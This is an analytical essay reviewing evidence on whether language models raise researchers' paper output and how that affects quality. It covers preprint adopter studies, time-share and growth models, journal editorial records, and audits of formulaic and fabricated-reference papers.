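All three groups found a stronger link among researchers who were less likely to be native English speakers. In Filimonovic and colleagues' data, the 2025 gain was 57% in native English-speaking countries and 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English. Liu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in biomedicine.

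The natural explanation is that language models make papers faster to write. A chemist who once needed weeks to describe a finished result in good English can now do it much faster. That would raise the share of results that get written up without increasing the number of results.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly good but indirect. Kusumegi and colleagues judged language background from names and institutions, which is a rough guide. Asian-named authors at institutions in English-speaking countries presumably include many fluent speakers, but bioRxiv was the only preprint server in the study where they gained significantly less than Asian-named authors in Asia. Researchers in different countries also face different career pressures, which could affect how they use the time they save.

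The difficulty of writing in English also can't explain all of the gains, because output rose among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries too, by 23.7% to 46.2% in the original estimates. These authors may have drafted faster, but the models could also have helped them with coding or analysis. Someone who uses a model to write an abstract may well use it to clean data, and the detector would flag only the abstract. Filimonovic and colleagues found a larger 2025 gain in coding-intensive subfields (97%) than in writing-intensive ones (62%). This is weak evidence, since only 2,122 of their researchers counted as coding-intensive, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if the models helped only with prose.

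### Polished prose and the quality of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether better-written papers are still more likely to be good research. They scored abstracts for complexity, with longer sentences and words scoring higher, and checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by mid-2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers.

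Publication by mid-2024 is a crude test, because many good papers were still under review. So the researchers repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. They found the same reversal, but the coefficients were small. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 25-point rise in complexity was associated with scores about 0.13 higher for unassisted papers and about 0.08 lower for LLM-assisted ones.

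The team concludes that complex AI prose often hides weak science. One member, Mathijs de Vaan, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that editors now have to evaluate more papers, including weaker ones that look good on the outside. The team's conclusion is plausible, but reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it. The finding most strongly supports the claim that editors can no longer use polished writing as a sign of careful work. It doesn't show whether adopters' extra papers are worse than the papers they would have written anyway.

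Filimonovic and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they ranked journals by how often other journals cite them, giving more weight to citations from prestigious journals. The average rank of AI-assisted authors' articles rose by only about 1% in 2024 and 2025, and this increase disappeared when the team classified authors by their single-authored work. The number of articles in the top 5% of journals grew by 81%, and the number elsewhere grew by 71%. The two teams therefore agree that the gain is mainly in the number of papers, with little sign that average quality improved.

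The journal results are some evidence against dilution, at least among social scientists whose articles passed peer review. If the extra articles were much weaker, the average journal rank should have fallen. But top journals accept a limited number of articles, so when AI-assisted authors win more of those places, other authors may lose them. An 81% gain relative to comparable authors could therefore occur without any increase in the total amount of top-ranked research. A journal's rank is also only a rough guide to the substance of any one article, and a journal's internal records allow a more direct check.

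### Wider reading

Language models may also change what researchers read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to arXiv to compare people arriving from Bing with people arriving from Google, before and after the change. Bing users began opening books at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to Google users, and the papers they opened were about two months newer.

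After adopting language models, researchers cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. The shift towards newer work held up better than the increase in books, which was not statistically significant on SSRN and mostly disappeared when Kusumegi and colleagues compared papers with the same first or last author.

If researchers find relevant work that they would otherwise have missed, their research could improve in ways that paper counts don't capture. Finding such work could also ease the crowding that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, where new ideas get lost among too many papers. But newer and less famous references are not necessarily better, and none of these studies tested whether the wider reading led to better results.

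### Newer models

Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and before research agents that can search the literature or run an analysis largely on their own. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the effects of later systems to be far larger than the ones they measured. Those systems can also help with more than writing, so even a correct estimate for 2023 would be a poor guide to how much research a scientist can do with AI in 2026.

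Filimonovic and colleagues' data run to the end of 2025, and their estimated gain grew every year. Better models could explain this growth, but so could wider use or the delay between writing an article and publishing it. Such studies will also get harder to repeat. De Vaan estimates that the share of arXiv papers with AI-generated writing rose from almost zero to around 30% by 2024, and Filimonovic and colleagues expect their marker words to become less distinctive as AI writing spreads. Once nearly every researcher uses a language model, the few who don't will be too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

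## How far faster writing alone can raise output

Writing is only part of the work behind a paper, so writing faster can raise a researcher's output only so much. That limit gives a rough test of the adopter estimates. If adopters' output rose by more than faster writing could produce, something else must have contributed.

### The time-share formula

Suppose each paper takes 100 hours of work, 25 of them spent writing. If a tool makes writing five times faster, the writing takes 5 hours and the whole paper takes 80. The researcher can now produce five papers in the time that four used to take, a gain of 25%.

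More generally, let s be the share of the work that goes into writing, and let a be the number of times faster writing becomes. The other work still takes 1 − s of the original time and writing now takes s/a, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/a)

If writing takes a share s of the time needed to produce a paper, faster writing alone can multiply output by at most 1 / (1 − s). With s at 25%, output would rise by only a third even if writing took no time.

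The formula assumes that researchers spread the saved time over every stage of their next papers. If they do, each extra paper involves as much research as the old ones, so the increase in papers is a real increase in results, even though the tool helped only with writing.

We can also use the formula to find what share of the work, s, writing must take up to allow a given gain, g. If writing took no time with AI, s would be g / (1 + g). The original 36.2% estimate for arXiv would then require writing to take up about 27% of the work, and the largest estimate, 89.3% for one group on bioRxiv, would require about 47%. But writing still took time in 2023 and 2024, so we need some measure of how much time the models saved.

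*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang) reports an online experiment from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a short report. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. The Overleaf group averaged 27 minutes on the second task, and the ChatGPT group averaged 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%. Graders who did not know which group a text came from also rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

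If writing takes 40% less time, it would have had to make up about 66% of the work to produce the 36.2% gain. Even someone who did nothing but write would gain only 67%, so this saving alone could not produce the 89.3% gain.

The 40% figure probably understates how much time ChatGPT saved the people who used it. A fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it, and 10–20% of the other group did. Adjusting for this suggests a saving of very roughly 60%. The table gives the share of the work that writing would have to take up under each assumption.

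| Estimated gain in output | Free writing | 60% of writing time saved | 40% of writing time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (low corrected estimate) | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| 25% (high corrected estimate) | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 36.2% (original, arXiv) | 27% | 44% | 66% |
| 89.3% (original, Asian-named authors in Asia, bioRxiv) | 47% | 79% | Impossible |

AI may save less time on scientific writing than it did on these tasks. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks needed fairly generic prose and did not require precise facts. A third of the ChatGPT group handed in its first answer unedited, which would be reckless in a scientific paper. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim 2026) cites a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Later models write much better than GPT-3.5, but the preprint study's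 data end in June 2024, so most of its adopters were using models from around the time of the experiment.

### How much of the work is writing

*Advancing science or advancing careers?* (Aubert Bonn and Pinxten, 2021) reports an October 2019 survey of how researchers, mostly in medicine and the life sciences in Flanders, divided their time. The 93 who worked full time spent 12.9% of their working hours writing papers, 28.7% on hands-on research such as lab work and data analysis, and 13.5% on keeping up to date. They spent the rest on supervision, reviewing, grant applications and administration.

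Writing makes up 31% of the work behind a paper if that work is just hands-on research and writing, and 23% if it also includes keeping up to date. The first share is similar in an older survey. Chemistry World reports that respondents to *Nature*'s 2016 jobs survey spent 38% of their time on research and 16% on writing papers, so writing took 30% of the time spent on the two.

With s between 23% and 31%, cutting writing time by 40% would raise output by 10–14%, and cutting it by 60% would raise output by 16–23%. Even if writing took no time, output would rise by only 31–45%. Faster writing could therefore account for most of the corrected range of 7–25%. It could explain the original arXiv estimate only if writing had come to take almost no time, and it could not explain the largest estimate.

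These are averages from small or informal surveys, and some researchers spend far more of their time writing. A researcher who struggles with English and spends half their working time on writing would produce 25% more if writing took 40% less time. This fits the larger gains among researchers who are less likely to be native English speakers.

### What could fill the gap

Models can also speed up parts of research other than writing. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed two German research organisations and found that 43.2% of respondents used AI to write code. In Elsevier's survey, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 38% of respondents used AI to analyse data, the same share as used it to draft papers.

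When Pearson Lab (2016) polled about 95 neuroscientists, the median respondent spent 26% of their research time on data analysis, slightly more than on collecting data. If writing takes 25% of the work and analysis another 26%, cutting the time for both by 40% would raise output by 26%, compared with 11% for writing alone. It is uncertain whether models save that much time on analysis, especially after including the time researchers spend checking the code.

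Help with grant applications could also add papers, because it frees time for research. The Flemish researchers spent 9.4% of their time on applications. If they cut that time by 40% and spent the saved hours on papers, their output would rise by about 7%.

Researchers might also put less work into each paper. If writing takes 25% of the work on a paper and models cut writing time by 40%, researchers could produce 36.2% more papers in the same total hours only by doing about 22% less research for each one.

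Researchers may also write up results they already have. Suppose a field spends 4,500 hours obtaining 100 results and 1,500 hours writing up 60 of them, at 25 hours each. If writing a paper now takes 15 hours, the same 1,500 hours are enough to write up all 100, and output rises by 67%. The ceiling of 1 / (1 − s) does not apply, because the extra papers require no new research.

Finally, part of the gap may not exist, given the selection and dating problems in the original estimates.

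### Which results become papers

The effort of writing also affects which results researchers publish. Suppose a field has 100 results, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and researchers write up a result only if its value exceeds the effort of writing it up, measured on the same scale. If writing up a result takes 40 units of effort, they publish the 60 results worth more than 40. If the effort falls to 10, they publish 90.

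| | Writing costs 40 | Writing costs 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 | 90 | +50% |
| Average value | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Total value | 4,200 | 4,950 | +18% |
| Total value, less 25 per paper for readers and reviewers | 2,700 | 2,700 | None |

The average paper is worse, but the literature still contains every result that researchers would have published before, and its total value is 18% higher. So a fall in average quality doesn't show that science is worse off. However, the gain in value is much smaller than the 50% rise in papers.

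The last row includes the effort of reviewing and reading the papers. The 30 extra papers are worth 25 each on average, so if each one takes 25 to review and read, the gain disappears. However, authors now spend 900 on writing instead of 2,400, and they could put the 1,500 they save into research. In Achim's much more detailed model of peer review, making papers easier to produce can likewise reduce the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify, while total surplus, which also counts the effort saved, could rise or fall.

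The example assumes that authors care only about a result's value. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) assumes that authors also benefit from every paper they write, whether or not anyone uses it, because hiring committees count publications. Suppose this career credit is worth 10 per paper. Authors then publish 70 papers when writing costs 40 and all 100 when it costs 10. The extra papers are worth 15 each on average, less than they cost readers, so total value after readers' costs falls by 11%, from 2,800 to 2,500.

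A cap on submissions could counteract this. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) examines limits such as arXiv's, now two submissions a month, which make authors choose among their own papers. Authors may know which of their papers are weakest, so the server doesn't have to judge quality. In the original example, a limit that kept only the best 75 of the 90 papers would remove exactly the 15 whose burden on readers outweighs their value. A real cap would be less precise because it applies to each author separately, so it would hold back someone with several good papers at once.

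Authors may also misjudge the value of their results. If faster writing leads them to publish many useful null results they had dismissed, the extra papers could be worth more than the example implies.

### Bottlenecks in the production of ideas

The threshold example holds the number of results fixed. Growth economists model where new results come from, usually with an equation for the production of ideas. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use this version:

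new knowledge = research productivity × existing knowledge × number of scientists

One model calculates research productivity by multiplying four factors, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying out the tests. Writing up the results is not among them, so in this model faster writing adds to knowledge only if it frees scientists to do more of those four tasks.

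Because the four factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in one of them makes research ten times as productive. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) makes a less optimistic assumption. In its model, the rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the output of every research task, with more weight on tasks whose output is low. A negative parameter, θ, sets how much extra weight those tasks get. If θ is extremely negative, each advance needs a fixed amount of every task, and the time-share formula gives exactly the effect of speeding up one set of tasks, with s as their share of research spending.

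Bottlenecks can also be less strict than fixed proportions imply. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ at about −1 for the median field, though by comparing teams of people, not people and machines. At θ = −1 the ceiling rises from 1 / (1 − s) to 1 / (1 − s)², because researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For s = 30%, output would then rise by up to 104% if writing took no time, compared with 43% under fixed proportions. With a 40% saving in writing time, though, the gains are 15% and 14%, so the choice of θ matters only when writing takes very little time. Extra prose is a poor substitute for an experiment, so fixed proportions are probably more accurate for writing.

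Jones supports the case for bottlenecks with examples of research tasks that machines already do far better than people. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer about a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold was a similar leap in predicting protein structures, but drug developers still have to find a compound that works and test it in cells, animals and people.

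The same model allows much faster progress if AI takes over enough of the tasks. If machines account for a third of research spending and θ = −1, AI with unlimited productivity at all machine tasks and a quarter of the tasks people now do would raise the rate of progress at most fourfold. If that share rises from a quarter to 90%, the limit is 225-fold. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller gains in fields where experiments take up much of the work.

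Many bottlenecks in biomedicine are delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists grant decisions that take 12 to 18 months, patient recruitment that takes years, and the time needed to breed mice and sometimes to let them age. He also describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its system's six parts uses AI to design drugs. Much of the speed came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby.

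Such delays don't limit output the way working hours do. Waiting months for a mouse to age takes very little work, so a lab can run other projects in the meantime, as long as it has the animals, instruments and money. A lab that can afford ten experiments a year will get results from ten experiments, however fast it writes. It can publish more papers only by writing up more of those results or splitting them into smaller papers.

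Checking is another bottleneck. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention and can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. As writing gets easier, authors write more papers, but once readers' attention is used up, the number they check stays the same. They increasingly trust well-known authors without checking and ignore unknown ones. Kusumegi and colleagues also expect editors to rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions as polished prose becomes a less useful signal. If AI reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing, Kuhle's result reverses, so readers check more papers and unknown authors benefit.

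Achim describes how the amount of checking could fall when papers become easier to produce. Editors in this model can't see a researcher's ability, so they treat an ambitious project as a sign of it. Easier production lets weaker researchers imitate ambitious work, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewing then seems less worthwhile, so they do less of it. This decline would not happen if editors could observe quality directly, so the argument depends on AI being better at producing convincing papers than at helping editors assess them.

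### Acemoglu and Charles Jones on growth

Economists disagree about how quickly AI will remove these bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu with Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones). Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by at most 0.90% in total over ten years, but he leaves out any effect on the process of science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within a decade. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about what AI would do for research if those advances came sooner.

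Charles Jones took the possibility more seriously in 2024, using 10% annual growth as a thought experiment for a world where AI can replace people in innovation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he still considers faster growth distinctly possible but expects "weak links" to delay it, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. His slides for a talk of the same name also include a "business as usual" scenario. Growth has stayed near 2% a year through electricity, computers and the internet, and perhaps those inventions only kept it from slowing. AI could be the next such invention.

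In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and explodes before 2060, unless people still have to do some essential tasks.

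Acemoglu and Jones therefore differ mainly over how soon AI will take on the parts of research that now limit progress. Rising paper counts do little to show who is right, because faster writing would raise the counts in either case.

### Where the saved time goes

Faster writing can still speed up science. Suppose a paper takes 100 hours, including 25 for writing, and a model cuts the writing time by 10 hours. A researcher who spends the saved time on similar papers will produce 11% more of them. If the researcher instead spends it on research for the same papers, they can do 13% more research for each, but the paper count won't change.

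The Flemish researchers wanted to raise hands-on research from 28.7% of their time to 36.1%, but they also wanted to spend more time writing papers. They hoped to take the hours from administration and grant applications. In Elsevier's survey, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, only 45% felt they had enough time for research, while 68% said the pressure to publish had increased. That pressure is a reason to expect researchers to spend much of the time they save on additional papers.

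Clearer papers could also spread ideas faster. In the threshold example, if better writing cut the effort required of readers and reviewers from 25 to 20 per paper, the literature's value minus that effort would rise by 17% instead of staying flat. But clear prose mostly helps people understand a paper, and they would still have to check its data or its proof.

Better data could show how researchers use the time they save on writing. Study registrations and ethics approvals usually come before the write-up, so they can show whether researchers who adopt AI are starting more studies. If their paper counts rise much faster than their new studies, the likely causes are write-ups of existing results or thinner papers. Anthropic's survey of social scientists found a pattern like this among regular users of coding agents, though they may have been finishing older projects faster. If adopters were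 putting the time into better research, we'd expect larger samples or more experiments per paper, even where their paper counts stayed flat.

To test whether clearer writing helps, researchers could give editing help to a random half of a set of finished manuscripts, without changing the results. They could then compare how well readers understand the two halves and how soon other teams reuse their methods or data.

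## What journal records and audits show about substance

The adopter studies found that researchers who use language models publish more, but they gave only indirect evidence of whether the extra papers are any good. Editors' decisions and audits of what papers contain provide more direct evidence.

### Why submissions tell more than published papers

Editors and reviewers help shape published articles by choosing them over other manuscripts and usually having the authors revise them. If AI doubles the number of weak manuscripts a journal receives and the editors reject them all, the journal's published articles won't change.

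Cokyasar's *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) analysed 1.84 million articles that leading engineering journals published between 2015 and 2025. Words typical of language models appeared in abstracts 82% more often than the earlier trend implied, yet the number of articles and their length in pages stayed within 4% of trend. The published articles would look much the same whether these journals received far more manuscripts and rejected the extra ones or received no more than usual.

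Submissions show what authors wrote before editors selected or revised it. They also show that most authors thought their work had a chance of being accepted, because review can take months and few people would risk that delay for a manuscript they thought hopeless.

### Submissions to one management journal

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (*More Versus Better*, 2026) analysed the records of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal that all four authors help to edit. The records cover 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. In an independent test, Pangram misclassified fewer than one in 1,000 human texts as AI writing. They also scored 230 full manuscripts and found that those with high-scoring abstracts usually showed heavy AI use throughout.

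The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the rise to AI, because submissions with little AI writing fell while those with more of it rose. But authors who would have submitted anyway also started using AI. Suppose a journal goes from 100 submissions, all written without AI, to 142, of which 82 contain AI writing. There are more AI-written submissions than the increase of 42, but 40 of them may replace papers that the same authors would have written unaided. The other 42 could have come from growth in the field.

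The "before" period runs to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so if AI was already raising submissions by then, 42% understates the change. But submissions were also rising before ChatGPT, and the comparison doesn't subtract that trend. If they had been growing by 5% a year, the trend alone would have added about 10% between the two periods, leaving a 29% rise to explain.

Abstracts also became harder to read, at least according to a standard formula called Flesch Reading Ease:

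score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12, and adding a syllable to every tenth word cuts that to about 4. At *Organization Science* the average score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Abstracts with more AI writing had longer words, more jargon and more nouns made from verbs, such as "operationalization". They also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specifics, such as numbers.

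Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, but the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also found longer and more complex words in LLM-modified texts, yet the 20 experts in its pilot study rated LLM-improved texts as more understandable overall, so long words may not trouble specialists much. The fall in readability is good evidence that writing style changed but a poor guide to the research itself, especially since polished prose had already become a less reliable sign of quality among preprints.

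### What the editors decided

Editors at *Organization Science* reject many papers without review. The best outcome for the rest is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
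| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a moderate amount of AI writing did about as well as papers with very little, but those above 30% did much worse. The 3.2% in the bottom row is probably a little too low, because 46 of the 144 reviewed papers in that group had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because many were recent. Most of the gap comes from the first screening. Among reviewed papers with a decision, editors invited revisions for 15% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with the least AI writing.

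The gap in rejection rates remained after Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for readability, so long words can't explain it. They think editors were judging the research and probably didn't recognise the AI writing. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for 2025, when many academics thought they could spot the style. If some editors were penalising the style, the rejection rates exaggerate the difference in substance.

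When the team compared papers by the same author, more AI writing no longer made a significant difference to decisions. This suggests that AI-heavy papers did badly largely because of who was submitting them. The comparison is less certain than the main result because it depends on authors who submitted papers with different amounts of AI writing. Those authors may have used AI mainly on their weaker projects.

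Many researchers hope AI will help them get past editors who are put off by imperfect English. Gartenberg and colleagues tested this using teams whose members all worked at institutions outside six mainly English-speaking countries, only a rough guide to who needs help with English. Editors were about 32 percentage points more likely to reject these teams' papers without review. A fully AI-written abstract raised the chance of rejection by about 19 points, and the penalty was no smaller for these teams. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavy AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these. So AI may have done these teams no harm at the review stage, but there is no sign that it got more of their papers past the editors. The large output gains among researchers who are less likely to be native English speakers therefore needn't mean that selective journals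 are accepting more of their work.

Over 30% of the journal's recent reviews also contain some AI writing. The team compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing emphasised theory more and data less, but they had no measurable effect on whether editors rejected the paper, possibly because editors were ignoring them.

All of this evidence comes from one journal, and Pangram, like the detectors in the adopter studies, misses authors who use AI only for code or analysis. The four editors used AI to write code and outline parts of their own article, but they revised the text heavily and it scored 8.8%. A score above 70% therefore mostly identifies authors who left a model's text largely unchanged, and they may have been just as hands-off with the research. The results are better evidence about that way of using AI than about AI use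 in general.

### Pressure to publish

If AI makes papers easier to write, researchers whose employers reward publication counts should increase their output most. Business schools rarely announce how much they reward each paper, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred it from how schools reacted to a ranking. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how many papers they published in a list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then started publishing much more in those journals.

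The team classed a school as a "responder" if its annual publications in the listed journals rose by more than the median between 1990–2004 and 2005–2020. They paired 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published similar amounts before 2005, and compared how submissions to *Organization Science* changed after ChatGPT:

extra submissions = change at responders − change at paired schools

The increase was 0.101 papers per school per month, or about 1.2 per year. None of it came from papers with little AI writing, as we would expect if easier writing and publication incentives together caused the increase.

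However, 0.060 of the 0.101 came from papers with AI scores of 15–30%, which did as well with editors as any other group, and only 0.014 came from papers scoring above 70%. So most of the extra papers were not the kind that editors usually turned away. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong also lowered the estimate to 0.067, which was not significant at the 5% level. And a school may have published more after 2005 because it hired more researchers, who might also be quicker to adopt new tools. The team concede in Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* that the analysis is not perfect. It modestly supports the idea that incentives amplify AI's effect on paper counts, but gives little reason to think that the extra papers are bad.

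### Formulaic papers from a health survey

Unlike a writing detector, an audit can examine the research itself. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is designed to interview and examine around 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. Its most recent release has more than 700 variables, which free software can download and analyse. A researcher can pick one variable and one disease, test whether they are associated, and have a publishable result very quickly.

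Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two databases for papers of this kind and read them in full. They found 341 papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

The team used depression as a test case. Twenty-eight papers had linked it to something, such as vitamin C intake or an overactive bladder, and each link was statistically significant. By convention, this means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The convention is too lenient when researchers test many factors, because 100 factors with no connection to depression should produce about five significant links. Suchak and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction,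 which ranks *n* results from strongest to weakest and adjusts each probability (p):

adjusted p = p × n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / rank

With 28 results, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The weakest link, with blood pressure, had a p of 0.044, which becomes 0.044 × 28 × 3.93 / 28 = 0.17, well above 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

The figure of 13 depends on the method, and all 28 links would pass a less strict correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, which leaves out the sum in brackets. But both calculations count only published links. Researchers presumably tested many other factors without success, and counting those tests would make either correction stricter. We can't tell how many of the 28 links are false, but most readers probably can't rely on them.

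The team also looked at 14 papers on one marker of inflammation. Ten of them used only some of the available years of data. Two of the papers linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had data for 1999–2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results makes it easier to find significant links.

The audit is much weaker evidence about AI. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI helped to produce these papers, but they didn't measure its use. The jump from four papers a year to 33 came in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, were first reported in the 2010s, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. The share of papers with a primary author affiliated with an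 institution in China also rose, from two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 to 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards. Language models probably sped up a practice that was already growing. Whatever the cause, the number of papers in this niche rose almost fifty-fold, and it is hard to believe that knowledge about health grew by a similar amount.

### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are easier to connect to language models, which often produce convincing references to papers that don't exist. In *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. For each of the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, a number that should belong to only one paper, they checked whether the title matched the identifier. They used software and a language model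 to filter out formatting errors, then searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had its title.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that about 91% of the references the system had flagged were fabricated. The audit can't show what caused the increase. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. Uncritical use of those tools is therefore the most likely explanation, though Topaz and colleagues name paper mills and deliberate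 misconduct as other possible sources.

One in 277 is still under 0.4% of papers. The true share is probably higher, because the team didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed and left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. References to imaginary papers seem especially likely to lack one. Even if the true share were ten times higher, about 96% of papers would have no fabricated references. A paper can also cite a source that doesn't exist and still report a sound experiment. The audit is strong evidence that a small but fast-growing minority of authors don't check a model's output and that reviewers often miss the errors, but it is not strong evidence about the typical paper.

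### Do citations tell a different story?

Two studies link LLM-assisted writing to higher citations, which would be unexpected if AI-assisted papers were mostly worthless. McCreery and Naser (2026), in the *Journal of Informetrics*, found this link across 1.17 million engineering papers. *The Use of Large Language Models and Their Association With Enhanced Impact* reports a similar link for papers posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv between 2022 and 2024.

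But these papers might have attracted more citations anyway. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) tracked papers containing words that language models use especially often. Between 2016 and 2022, mostly before the models were in wide use, such papers received 10% to 24% more citations than the world average for their field and age. In 2023 they received 4% more. The arrival of AI-assisted papers may have pulled the group's average down, even though the 2023 figure alone would make them look slightly better than average.

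Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared papers over equal periods after publication. It found no consistent citation advantage or disadvantage for AI-assisted papers.

Studies that identify AI writing by its vocabulary may also become less reliable. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, draws some of its marker words from the engineering study and warns that their frequency is "not a stable instrument". In grant abstracts from two of the three agencies it covers, that frequency has dropped well below its 2024–2025 peak. Researchers may be using AI less, or newer models may use fewer of those words.

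Even a well-measured citation advantage would be an uncertain sign of substance. Researchers cite papers to build on them, but also to fill in background or to disagree. A clearer abstract or a fashionable topic could attract more citations for work of the same quality, and researchers who write about AI, a fashionable topic, are presumably quick to use it in their writing. Citations do at least show that someone thought a paper worth mentioning. The citation evidence counts against the view that AI-assisted papers are generally much worse than others once they are public, but it doesn't show that they are better.

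### Three claims about quality

People who say that AI is lowering the quality of science may mean that the average paper is worse, that there are no more good papers than before despite the extra ones, or that the good papers are worse than they would have been without AI. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support the others.

The share of papers worth revising can fall even as their number rises. At *Organization Science*, editors invited revisions for 430 of the 3,525 papers with AI scores below 30% (12.2%) and 55 of the 1,190 papers with higher scores (4.6%). Suppose that nobody would have written those 1,190 papers without AI, and that they took no invitations from other papers. They would then have lowered the share of papers that editors thought worth revising from 12.2% to 10.3%, but raised the number of such papers by 13% without making the original 430 any worse.

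The best-supported claim is that the average paper is worse, at least among submissions to this journal and studies based on NHANES. The evidence is weaker for published work as a whole, because editors reject many of the worst papers and the citation studies find no consistent deficit.

It is much harder to tell whether the number of good papers has risen, because journals have limited space. For example, a journal that publishes 80 articles a year and receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them good, would accept 8%. If submissions rose to 1,420, it would accept 5.6%, whether the number of good ones rose to 130 or stayed at 100. So neither a falling acceptance rate nor the steady number of articles in engineering journals shows whether the supply of good papers has grown.

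If a journal rejects good papers for lack of room, they should later appear in other journals. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for manuscripts their journal had rejected. Of those with AI scores above 70%, they found 1.9%, or about eight papers, in other journals, none of them selective. Of those with scores below 15%, they found 0.8%. Many of the rejected manuscripts were probably still under review elsewhere, and the numbers are too small to show much beyond the fact that some AI-heavy papers do get published.

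The evidence is weakest for the claim that good papers have become worse. Papers with moderate AI writing did no worse with editors than papers with almost none, and individual authors did not do significantly worse when they used more of it. Good papers could still be getting worse, because authors might be starting new papers when they would once have improved the current one, or reviewers who rely on AI might be missing problems in the data. None of these studies measured the quality of the best papers over time.

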